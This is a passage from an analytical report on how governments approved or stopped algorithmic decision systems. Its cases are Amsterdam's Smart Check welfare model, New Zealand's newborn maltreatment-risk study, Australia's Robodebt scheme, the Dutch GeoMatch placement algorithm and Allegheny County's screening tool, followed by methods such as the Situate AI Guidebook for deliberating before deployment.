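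The city later presented the episode as a success. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, a collection of examples from city staff, credits the council with "valuable input" on Smart Check but does not mention that the council asked the city to stop.

### Testing and reweighting the model

In May 2022 the city's analytics team ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

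The team first had to define bias. The city chose to compare the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports obtained figures for the original model that show how much the measured bias depends on this choice.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Group that fares worse |
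|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flags (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong than flags on non-Dutch applicants. Someone who believed that flags should be equally likely to be correct for both groups could have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

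The team also measured the caseworkers' bias, which few agencies do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, so they reweighted the training data. To take an invented example, suppose 60 of 100 past investigations of non-Western applicants found a problem, compared with 50 of 100 for Western applicants. If each non-Western case with a problem counts as 0.92 of a case and each one without a problem counts as 1.125, the 60 become about 55 and the other 40 become 45. Similar weights in the opposite direction raise the Western figure from 50 to 55. Problems are then equally common in both groups in the training data, so the model is less likely to treat the characteristics of non-Western applicants as signs of a problem.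 The city adjusted its actual weights in the same directions.

The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared on the city's measure. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened two other gaps. Flags on Dutch applicants became even less reliable compared with flags on non-Dutch applicants, and full-time parents became worse off compared with other people.

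The first of these effects is hard to avoid. If problems really are more common in one group's records, a model cannot in general equalise both the rate of false alarms and the reliability of its flags across groups. The city had to choose between them, and elected politicians might have wanted to make that judgement about fairness themselves.

### Who heard about it before the pilot

While building Smart Check, the city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. In internal tests, the reweighted model also seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning, who joined after the reweighting, took the results as permission to go on "because it was fair".

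Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally for nearly two years, saw the plan in February 2023 and disagreed with it. He wrote to officials that correcting for nationality would not guarantee fairness for smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, or those of them living in certain postcodes. His main objection, which no reweighting could have resolved, was that the city should not use past behaviour to judge what its citizens would do.

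Officials had scheduled the pilot for March 2023, the same month the city council learned about the project. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, thought a fraud prevention algorithm deserved discussion, but found that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. She later complained that the city's many protocols had obscured political questions such as "What is bias?"

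Officials described the model more confidently in the public register. They stated as fact that it could judge which applications to investigate better than a staff member could, and wrote that it treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Both claims came from tests on past applications. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the algorithm as out of use but still lists these advantages and omits the pilot's results.

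### What the pilot found

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, from April to July according to the register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. This time the flags had consequences, although one employee checked each flag before any investigation began and another made the final decision on the benefit.

Smart Check was meant to reduce investigations, but it increased them. It was also hardly any better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation. Its bias had changed direction, as shown in this summary of which groups it wrongly flagged more often.

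| Process | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, tested in 2022 | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, tested on past applications | Almost no gap between Western and non-Western | Men |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model probably flagged too many applicants because it was trained on records in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the score threshold for a flag was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The new bias was harder to explain than the excess flags.

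Some of that bias may have been chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A gap of 22% would then mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, and a fair model would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, a fair model would produce a 22% gap only about one time in thirty.

Staff also decided which flags were wrong, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. If staff cleared women more readily than men, the model would appear more biased against women than it was.

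The comparison with caseworkers also has a weakness. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications. If so, the city's baseline came from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

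### The alderman's decision

Some members of the team were uncomfortable about continuing to test on real people. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. Still, he and others did not want to scrap Smart Check, and he suggested another 12 months of testing and refinement.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. A few months later he said that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000 in staff time and other expenses, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

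Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said her council had always maintained that. She and other advocates wanted the city to focus on problems such as the rising cost of living. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

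### New Zealand's study of newborns

New Zealand's plan began with a model by researchers at the University of Auckland, led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who also worked on the Allegheny tool. The model used government records to predict which young children would be maltreated. The Ministry of Social Development then tested the idea on historical data about all newborns. The ministry's *Predictive Modelling* reports that about four in ten of the 5% of babies with the highest scores would have a confirmed finding of maltreatment by age ten. The other six would have none, although some maltreatment is never discovered.

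Officials thought it was too early to send help to families based on these scores. They did not know whether the services would benefit the families, or whether the model would find children whom health workers had missed. To find out, they proposed to score all roughly 60,000 children born in 2015 and follow their records for two years. They would also compare the model's high-risk children with lists of families whom local health boards had already identified for intensive support.

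Families would have received the usual services, with nothing added or withheld because of the study. An independent safety board could have required officials to intervene in very high-risk cases.

Ethics reviewers received a fairly balanced account. When the ministry applied to a health and disability ethics committee in November 2014, it included two commissioned reviews that disagreed with each other, McLean reported from official documents in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*. Tim Dare, a University of Auckland ethicist who belonged to the team that developed the original model, had already reviewed the use of such models. From his review and others, the ministry concluded that good implementation could reduce the ethical problems or that the benefits plausibly outweighed them.

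Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician, wanted the whole study stopped. He wrote that it would do nothing about the causes of abuse, such as poverty, and was largely an "excuse for inaction". Aron Shlonsky, a professor of social work, found the project "very compelling", though he warned that targeting high-risk families could lead to cuts in services for everyone else. The application, which the ministry asked the committee to consider in secret, acknowledged the risk of identifying children in danger without a routine response.

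The committee never did. The briefing paper on the study was the first official advice Anne Tolley received as minister, a job she had held for only weeks. In it, officials asked her only to note progress and explained that they would calculate scores at birth and then observe the children's outcomes. They also recorded the ethical concerns of a board of senior officials and, according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015), warned that information about a child at very high risk could be in the system without anyone acting on it.

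Tolley wrote on the paper, "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats", and ordered the work to stop. The ministry withdrew its application.

### Whether the minister misunderstood

Accounts of her reason differ. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2021) interviewed Tolley for *Governing by Algorithm*, a teaching case, which reports that she thought the ministry meant to withhold services from children at risk. That was a misunderstanding. The ministry says she objected to producing risk scores in real time and then providing only the usual services, which would mean she understood the study and rejected it.

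The briefing could have led her to either view. The interviews took place seven years later, and the ministry had an interest in showing that it had explained the study properly.

Dare defended the study in 2015 by arguing that the children would have received exactly the same services without it. "Science collided with politics, and politics won", he wrote. He was right about the services, but the study would also have given officials a list of the babies at highest risk, which nobody would otherwise have had, and officials would ordinarily have left those babies to the existing services. Critics compared the study with what the government could do once it had the scores, rather than with having no study.

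Vaithianathan was among those critics, even though her research had led to the study. She told RNZ that she did not understand the "wait-and-watch" approach. She expected some of the children to come to serious harm and did not know how anyone would explain that officials had known of the risk since the children were born. She also doubted that the study would teach the ministry much more than its historical data had.

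But she was less cautious about the model than Tolley, and wanted the government to use it to offer families early help and to evaluate the results closely. In *Economics professor disappointed by limited plans for child abuse prediction tool*, an article from AUT, her university at the time, she said that "children are the losers" and blamed the government's refusal on fear of "risky political and ethical territory".

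Officials might have avoided part of the problem by storing the records available at each birth and calculating the scores only two years later. They could still have checked the model's accuracy and compared it with the health boards' lists, and nobody would have held a warning about a particular baby without acting on it. But they would not have learned whether the system could run in real time, which was one of the study's aims. Some critics would also have objected to the government deliberately avoiding knowing the scores.

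### Explanation or politics

*Not on My Watch!* (Ballantyne, 2021) shows that Tolley stopped the New Zealand study in November 2014 and that the public heard about it only in July 2015, so public anger could not have been what stopped it. The outcry followed the release of her handwritten comment. She may still have anticipated a scandal, since she knew the paper could become public under New Zealand's freedom of information law.

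The briefing clearly prompted her decision, but it is much less certain that a better briefing would have changed it. A sentence stating that every child would still receive all the usual services would have corrected the misunderstanding that Bukowitz and O'Loughlin describe, but it would not have answered the objection in the ministry's account. Tolley also disliked the idea of officials knocking on doors because a computer had found a family prone to violence, and she believed that solutions usually came from communities.

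Brendan Boyle, the ministry's chief executive at the time, told Bukowitz and O'Loughlin that the ministry should have built the minister's understanding gradually before asking for her support. That seems right for an unfamiliar technology and a new minister, though she might have understood the study fully and still refused.

No one can know what the ethics committee would have decided, either. The children's commissioner, Russell Wills, was sure that no committee would accept a study that ruled out intervention. But the safety board could have required intervention, so he may have been judging a harsher plan than the one the committee received.

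The measurements gave Amsterdam enough reason to stop. The system led to more investigations and was no better at choosing them, so it had failed at its main task, whatever its bias. Yet when Groot Wassink explained his decision, he spoke about bias and the criticism he would have faced. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions mounting political pressure. The results and the politics are hard to separate, because the results would have given his critics their best argument.

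Bias alone does not explain Groot Wassink's decision well, since he returned to a process with a similar bias. He may have held the algorithm to a stricter standard because of the childcare scandal. There are reasonable arguments for doing so. A model applies the same fault to every application, and Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients, feared that officials would use it to avoid responsibility. The published accounts do not report what the team told Groot Wassink before he decided, or whether he would have kept an equally biased model if it had worked better than his staff.

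The explanations before the pilot had less effect on the decision. The Participation Council changed the model's inputs but could not prevent the trial, and de Zwart's letter did not delay it. The approvals from Deloitte and the data protection bodies helped the project proceed, but none could show how the model would perform on new applicants.

Both systems were also easy to stop. Amsterdam still had its caseworkers, and New Zealand's existing services had never depended on the model. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 other disputes and found that the outcome depended partly on how much the institution would lose by stopping and whether it had an alternative.

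Both governments left questions unanswered when they stopped. New Zealand later planned a small test of whether risk scores helped social workers assess about 20 historical cases, but the test could not show whether the model would have found babies whom the health boards missed. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process and has postponed it several times.

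## Systems approved despite warnings or missing information

In Amsterdam and New Zealand, a politician learned of a problem and stopped the system. In March 2015, an Australian Cabinet committee approved the scheme later known as Robodebt without learning that government lawyers doubted it was legal.

Robodebt was a rule-based automated system that compared two sets of records and did simple arithmetic, so it was not AI in the current sense. It is the main case here because a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, published the internal briefings behind it. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, quoted emails and briefs at length because she had so little direct evidence of what had happened. A later corruption investigation added more, so readers can follow the legal warning almost day by day.

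### How averaging creates a false debt

Australian law bases a welfare payment on what the recipient earns in each fortnight. The tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a whole year. The Robodebt system divided that total evenly among the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the recipient had declared, the system prompted the recipient to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, it treated the average as their actual income and raised a debt.

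Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above $100. (These rates are invented.) A woman works for half the year, earns $26,000 and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for the other half and correctly declares no income.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
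| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on her real income | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None | $50 |

The system would calculate an overpayment of $450 for each of 13 fortnights. She would get a demand for $5,850, plus a 10% penalty, although she owed nothing.

A recipient could trigger a debt by giving accurate information. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), some people confirmed online that their yearly income total was right, without any warning that the system would then average it. Disproving a debt could require payslips from five years earlier, but the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by one of the commission's experts,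 explains that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

### What staff knew

Two departments worked on the scheme. The Department of Human Services paid benefits and wanted the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was in charge of welfare policy.

In one year, Human Services found 260,000 people whose declared income did not match the tax data, but it had enough staff to review only about 30,000 of them, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Until then, staff had treated a mismatch as a reason to look at the file and contact the recipient or the employer, and had used averages only as a last resort.

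The designers tested averaging on past records and noted in December 2014 that it increased debts by 13%. That should have made them suspicious, because averaging only moves income from one fortnight to another and does not uncover any extra.

*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, was uneasy that nobody had tested the robodebt idea with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. Her director, Jason Ryman, shared her reservations but felt he had to hurry.

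In November 2014, a Social Services policy official wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that he could not see how anyone would defend the resulting debts in court. In December, an in-house lawyer advised more mildly that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

However, nobody told Human Services this before Christmas. One Social Services official later testified that the proposal was so bad it made him want to swear, and another that she had found it laughable. Neither had said so to Human Services, whose staff left the early meetings thinking Social Services quite liked the idea.

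In January 2015, Human Services' own lawyers answered three questions from Ryman about online notices and automatic decisions. He had not asked whether averaging was lawful, and they did not examine it. A week later a colleague drafted that question for the lawyers, but Ryman told her to hold off because, he said, "I think we are very safe".

The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that he honestly saw no difference in principle between the old last-resort averaging and the new automatic averaging, so he was probably not hiding anything. But because he was confident, the lawyers never got the chance to correct him.

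### How the warning disappeared

Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, took over as minister for social services in December 2014 and asked for ways to protect the welfare system, especially from fraud. Human Services included averaging among its proposals. The wording changed repeatedly over the next two months.

| Date in 2015 | Document | On averaging | On the law |
|---|---|---|---|
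| 15 January | Draft brief | The system will use "an income smoothing methodology" | Legislation may need to change |
| 20 January | Comments from Social Services | The method conflicts with the law | The proposal has no support in current legislation |
| 22 January | Revised description of the scheme | No mention | Only policy may need to change |
| 12 February | Final brief to Morrison | No mention | Social Services has advised that legislation would need to change |
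| 27 February | Draft Cabinet proposal | Income "equally distributed over the duration of employment" | – |
| 27 February, revised | Draft Cabinet proposal | The scheme "will not change how income is assessed" | No change needed |

The two departments negotiated the warning in the final brief. Social Services had wanted to tell Morrison that the scheme would fundamentally change how the government assessed income. Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary at Human Services, asked why the brief could not just say that the scheme needed legislation, and Social Services cut back its comments.

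Morrison therefore learned from the brief that the law would have to change, but not that the scheme relied on a calculation that could produce wrong debts. Up to this point the process resembled uncertainty absorption, because the shorter warning was still true. On 20 February he agreed that officials should develop the proposal and keep working on the legislation.

Mention of the legal problem was removed a week later. On 27 February Mark Withnell, the general manager at Human Services who had drafted much of the brief, met two officials from Social Services and told them that the revised scheme would not use averaging, although averaging remained part of the plan. He then had his staff delete the sentence about distributing income equally, replace it with the assurance that nothing would change, and record that the scheme needed no legislation.

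Comparing the figures in the two documents could have revealed that the plan still relied on income averaging. The brief put savings at $1.2 billion from 866,857 reviews, and the Cabinet proposal put them at $1.1 billion from the same number of reviews, supposedly without changing how staff assessed income. The department could handle only about 30,000 reviews a year by the old method, so it could not have done this. The royal commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been dropped.

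The corruption investigators judged some Social Services officials less harshly. They found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, did believe it for a time, and that the two officials who had met Withnell decided during March that the scheme needed no new legislation after all.

Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the scheme on 25 March. It was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone, and ministers relied mainly on summaries by the Department of Finance and gave little attention to the attached proposals. Tiered approval would not have solved this problem, because some of the most senior people in the government were already making the decision.

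### Warnings after the launch

By late January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with. News reports about false debts led the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, to ask whether the scheme was lawful.

Social Services first gave the Ombudsman only new internal advice that supported averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and said Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct their data, but the scheme had always included that option. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited his report whenever someone questioned whether the scheme was legal.

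Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals also ruled that an average could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected the individual cases and kept using averages for everyone else, which was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish those decisions. In 2018 a law firm reached the same conclusion in a draft opinion. The government did not have the draft finalised or act on it.

In November 2019, the government stopped basing debts solely on income averages, after its Solicitor-General advised that an average could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's income was steady. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts.

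### What the inquiries concluded

The royal commission's 2023 report found that Morrison had failed in his responsibility to ensure that Cabinet knew what the proposal involved and that it was lawful, a finding he rejected as wrong and unsubstantiated (The New Daily, 2023). The commission also concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent (InQueensland, *Gross betrayal, dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns*, 2023).

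The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. It found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015 and Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because their key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

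The two inquiries asked different questions, and a minister can fail in his responsibilities without being corrupt. But they also disagreed about Morrison's evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. The royal commission rejected this as untrue, in a passage that a minister read aloud in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The anti-corruption investigators found that staff had used averaging for years as a last resort, and saw no need to decide what Morrison had heard. They concluded that he had no reason to suspect the Cabinet proposal, because the head of Social Services had signed off on it.

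It is also unclear why officials wanted to avoid legislation. Wilson testified that Golightly had told her Morrison wanted to avoid it. Morrison denied saying so, and the investigators believed him. But on 2 February Marise Payne, the minister for human services, had spoken to Golightly and noted a question about what they could do without legislating. Officials may have treated Payne's question as an instruction from Morrison, the more senior minister, though the record does not prove it.

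### GeoMatch

COA, the agency that houses asylum seekers in the Netherlands, had warnings about GeoMatch, an algorithm it has been piloting. COA also decides which municipality refugees will live in once they have permission to stay, and GeoMatch is meant to send them where they have the best chance of finding work.

Independent bodies had given COA confidential assessments of the system. One warned that some variables "unmistakably relate to the ethnicity of those involved" and created a high risk of discrimination. The pilot went ahead anyway, and COA intends to use the system on a large scale, according to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*. The public learned of the warnings from university researchers and journalists at the investigative outlet Follow the Money, who had analysed the documents.

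The researchers say that the algorithm gives little weight to education and work experience, but that it matters whether someone is Syrian, Somali or Kurdish. They also object to how it allocates places. Suppose there is one place in a city and one in a small town, and the algorithm estimates two refugees' chances of finding work as follows.

| | City | Small town |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee A | 60% | 30% |
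| Refugee B | 40% | 15% |

If A gets the city because his chance of finding a job there is higher, B goes to the town and her chance falls from 40% to 15%. COA could defend this because 100 such pairs would produce about 75 jobs instead of 70. But that defence depends on the estimates, and if A scores higher mainly because of his nationality, B has lost the better place because of her nationality.

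COA continued with the system after the warning. It may have changed the variables or concluded that it had a legal justification for them, but Utrecht University's account comes from the system's critics and does not include a reply from the agency. Refugees could hardly challenge the decision to continue, because they do not know why they are sent to a particular place. COA's staff cannot see the algorithm's reasoning either, so they would struggle to notice if the warning proved right.

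### The Allegheny tool

Allegheny County disclosed far more about its screening tool than either of these agencies did about its own system. Outsiders could learn more about the tool, both before and after its launch, than Australia's Cabinet learned about Robodebt. The county asked for bids in 2014 and began using the tool in August 2016. It published a report on how the developers had built the model, an ethical analysis with the county's response, answers to common questions, and evaluations in 2018, 2019 and 2024.

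Pandey and Saxena argue that all this material still avoided the families' objection to treating poverty as a sign of danger. In their view, the documents replaced the political question of whether to build such a tool with the technical question of how to build it well.

The order of events supports their argument. The county had already settled on the kind of solution it wanted when it asked companies and researchers to propose "decision support tools". Later reviewers could improve or criticise the tool, but nobody had asked them to compare it with alternatives such as spending the money on help for poor families.

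The county described community engagement as a priority and held six meetings about the project. But the outside participants named in its process evaluation were mostly professionals, such as service providers, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no affected families listed as participants in any official document, though advocacy groups did attend and may have spoken for them. When people at the meetings asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, presenters explained that it used only data the county already had. This answered the question about privacy but did not address the objection about poverty.

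The strongest defence came from the ethical analysis, which argued that there were "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". Since the county has to screen reports somehow, a less accurate method would leave more children in danger and disturb more families needlessly. Someone who objects to the tool should be able to say what staff would do instead and why that would be better for children.

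However, this defence holds only if the model accurately predicts the right outcomes, and the foster placements and repeated referrals it predicts depend partly on how officials and callers already treat poor families. Tim Dare, who co-wrote the ethical analysis, had also worked on New Zealand's model with Rhema Vaithianathan, one of the Allegheny tool's developers. That does not make his argument wrong, but the county could have chosen a reviewer more independent of the developers.

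The evidence on race is mixed. An independent study in 2022 found that the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in how often the county investigated reports about them. Staff reduced the gap to 9% by considering each case as a whole and allowing for the tool's limitations. The county can cite this as a reason to keep people in charge of the decision. But these figures compare staff using the tool with the tool alone, not with staff who had no tool, so they don't show that the tool made decisions fairer.

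The county's openness still let critics quote its reasoning and dispute it while the tool was in use, whereas the public learned about Robodebt's legal advice years after the damage.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

These cases involve three different failures. An agency that wants to prevent a repeat has to know which one occurred, because a remedy for one may not prevent another.

| Failure | Example | Remedy | What would not help |
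|---|---|---|---|
| Someone withheld information | Cabinet did not learn about averaging | Send the original advice to the people who decide | Training ministers to read technical briefs |
| Someone received a warning and overrode it | COA continued the GeoMatch pilot | Require written reasons, and let an outside body stop the system | Commissioning another assessment |
| The information did not address the objection | Allegheny's reviews did not ask whether to score families | Decide whether to have the system before asking how to build it | Publishing more accuracy figures |

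To address withheld information, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law. It also recommended attaching any legal advice on that point and a statement of whether the government's own law office agrees. Australia had adopted these rules by February 2026.

They would have made it much harder to hide the 2014 advice, but ministers who read only summaries will miss an attachment, so the summary should include the lawyers' conclusion. Legal advice also depends on what officials tell the lawyers. Withnell could have argued that the old advice no longer applied because the scheme had changed. A worked example would be harder to get around. If officials had been required to show in the proposal how the system would treat a woman who worked for half the year, they would have had to either include the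 false debt or invent a different calculation.

The commission also recommended that departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they decided not to. Officials had left the law firm's draft unfinished in 2018.

Officials can be right to override a warning, since assessors can be too cautious or misunderstand a system. If COA had published the warning with its reasons for continuing, other people could have judged those reasons. But written reasons alone would not protect refugees from a bad decision. The royal commission suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness. It also wanted the appeals tribunal to publish its important welfare rulings, so that a department could not keep losing the same argument unnoticed. Both measures would expose an overridden warning sooner, but a regulator or court would still need the power to halt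 the system.

Oakland, California, has tried to make officials decide whether to have a system at all. Under a city ordinance, the council may approve surveillance technology only after considering a recommendation from a citizens' privacy commission and deciding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Under a similar rule in Allegheny County, elected officials would have heard the families' objection before the county asked for bids in 2014.

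Oakland's city council can still approve a system, and the rule works only if the city's privacy commission gets the facts. The commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff. A 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to give the commission documents it had requested.

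## Methods for discussing a proposed system before it is approved

Rules like Oakland's require officials to discuss a surveillance system before they approve it, but officials still have to work out what to ask and whom to involve. Researchers have developed question lists, explanation cards, presentation guidelines and mapping workshops that could help. There is some evidence from real decisions in England, where West Midlands Police has taken its data projects to an outside committee since 2019.

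### The Situate AI Guidebook

*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston et al., 2024) contains 132 questions and a workshop procedure for deciding whether an agency should develop or adopt a proposed AI tool. It points out that most toolkits for responsible AI assume someone has already decided to build the system. By the time a team asks whether it has suitable data, it may have invested too much to consider other ideas.

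One developer recalled that agency leaders had asked for a model to find fraud nobody suspected. The leaders seemed to see it as "this cool thing we could do", but the developer realised it would produce more referrals than staff could investigate.

Between November 2022 and June 2023, the researchers worked with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates, who represent people such as parents in child-welfare cases. Most came from four US agencies and three advocacy groups. The agencies could offer only a few frontline workers, so the researchers added social work students with field experience. Each participant suggested questions agencies should discuss, then commented on earlier participants' suggestions. The project overlapped with the interviews for *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, so the two studies are not independent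 evidence of what agencies lack.

| Group of questions | Number | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | If the tool worked perfectly, what problems might it create elsewhere? |
| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | Can we agree on what fairness means here? |
| Data and modelling constraints | 18 | Has the definition of the data changed over time? |
| Organisational governance | 24 | Who would ideally monitor the tool, and who actually will? |

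The agency appoints a facilitator, who chooses one or more of these groups of questions and invites people to a workshop. Developers can discuss the data questions among themselves, but the societal and legal questions need a wider range of people, including frontline workers and lawyers. Participants don't have to answer all 132 questions. For goals and intended use, the guidebook recommends 19 of the 52, and participants can swap in others.

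The facilitator writes down disagreements and questions nobody can answer yet, and the group returns to them later. A short report then gives the group's recommendation, the reasons for it, the remaining tasks and the main counter-arguments. The agency publishes the report and invites comments at public meetings and anonymously online.

The researchers had planned to require the group to reach consensus, but participants thought this was impractical. The report can therefore recommend a tool while recording that some people opposed it. This also seems better for an agency leader, since a forced consensus would hide objections she needs to hear.

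One frontline worker suggested that caseworkers meet on their own first and write down their concerns, because raising them in front of managers could be daunting. The same worker wanted attendance to be compulsory, since busy colleagues would otherwise stay away and the volunteers might not be typical.

The public's role is less clear. Community advocates helped write the questions, and the researchers list community members among the people who could discuss the societal and legal ones. But the researchers also say they designed this version for agency staff and that it needs more work before outsiders can use it directly.

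The agencies planned to pilot the guidebook, but the researchers had not studied whether it improved decisions by the time they published it. The questions are good evidence of what 32 people thought agencies were failing to discuss.

### Some of the questions applied to the benefits model

Suppose the agency with 10,000 benefit applications has tested a first version of its model on past records and has not yet decided whether to go ahead. The answers below are invented, except for the figures taken from the earlier example.

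| Question | What the group might answer | What the agency could do |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence shows that the problem exists? | 500 applications contain a material error, but nobody knows how many people were confused by the form. | Rewrite the form and count the errors again |
| If the tool worked perfectly, what problems might it create? | Staff would have to correct 500 applications, and the appeals team can handle only 200 disputes. | Plan for appeals before launch |
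| Can we agree on what fairness means here? | A developer points to equal recall in both groups. A caseworker points to false positive rates of 13.2% and 5.9%. | Ask the agency leader to choose a measure and explain why |
| Has the definition of the data changed? | Last year the agency raised the amount that counts as a material error. | Relabel the older records |
| Who would ideally monitor the tool, and who actually will? | Ideally an analyst, a caseworker and a lawyer. In practice, one analyst whose contract ends in June. | Fund the posts or do not start |

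The first answer could end the project. If a clearer form prevented 300 of the 500 errors, the base rate would fall from 5% to 2%. With the same recall and false positive rate, the model would flag 120 applications with errors and about 722 without, so its precision would fall from 30% to 14%. The group might recommend trying the form first and reconsidering the model in six months. The group's report could record a fraud manager's objection that a better form will not stop people who lie.

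How well the exercise works depends on how seriously people take it. The designers wanted to avoid yes-or-no questions, but a few of their examples can be answered that way. One question in the guidebook is whether affected people can take legal action, and a tired group could say "yes" and move on.

### Reviewing a proposal at each stage

Two American organisations also want agencies to decide whether to use AI before they decide how. The digital-rights group CDT (2025) recommends that an agency first decide explicitly whether AI is viable for the problem and better than alternatives that don't use AI. If the agency goes ahead, it should keep reconsidering that decision throughout development. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many state leaders accept claims about AI's benefits at face value and skip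 the question of whether to use it.

The main reason to review in stages is that rejecting a system early costs less. The agency in the example could drop its model after trying a new form, after the first test or after a pilot, and dropping it would cost more at each stage. Later reviews are still necessary because the team learns more as it works. Participants in the guidebook project expected their understanding of a tool's purpose to change once they knew what was possible with the data.

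Repeated reviews take staff time, and a project that has passed two may be harder to refuse at the third. A review at the idea stage also misses AI added by an update to software the agency already uses.

### Asking people to decide about the AMS algorithm

The guidebook's designers asked people what they would like to discuss. For *Better Together?*, Schmude and colleagues instead gave people explanations of a real system, Austria's AMS algorithm, and watched them decide whether to deploy it. The algorithm scored job-seekers' chances of finding work, classing chances above 66% as high and those below 25% as low. It was meant to save time, direct support to where it would work and make decisions less arbitrary. Critics warned that counsellors might rely on the scores too much and that the model would discriminate against marginalised groups. The algorithm went on hold in 2021 over privacy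 objections.

The 43 participants had no technical knowledge of machine learning. Twelve took part alone, and the other 31 took part in eight focus groups. Four of the groups came from relevant fields, such as job counselling and training, two consisted mainly of job-seekers, and two represented the general public.

Everyone first read a mock newspaper article with arguments for and against the algorithm, and voted on whether to deploy it. Participants then received explanations on sheets of paper, each with a question and a short answer. There were 36 in all, nine in each of four categories:

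- data, including its content and limitations
- system details, such as the inputs and how the model weighs them
- usage, meaning how counsellors would work with the system
- context, including its purpose and who is responsible for it

Participants started with the basic explanations and could ask for more detailed ones. They answered four questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald: whether he could correct his data, whether his chances were high, medium or low, what support he would get, and whether he could appeal. Each group then had ten minutes to reach a joint decision, and everyone voted again. In the groups, these individual votes were anonymous. People working alone had the same total time with the explanations.

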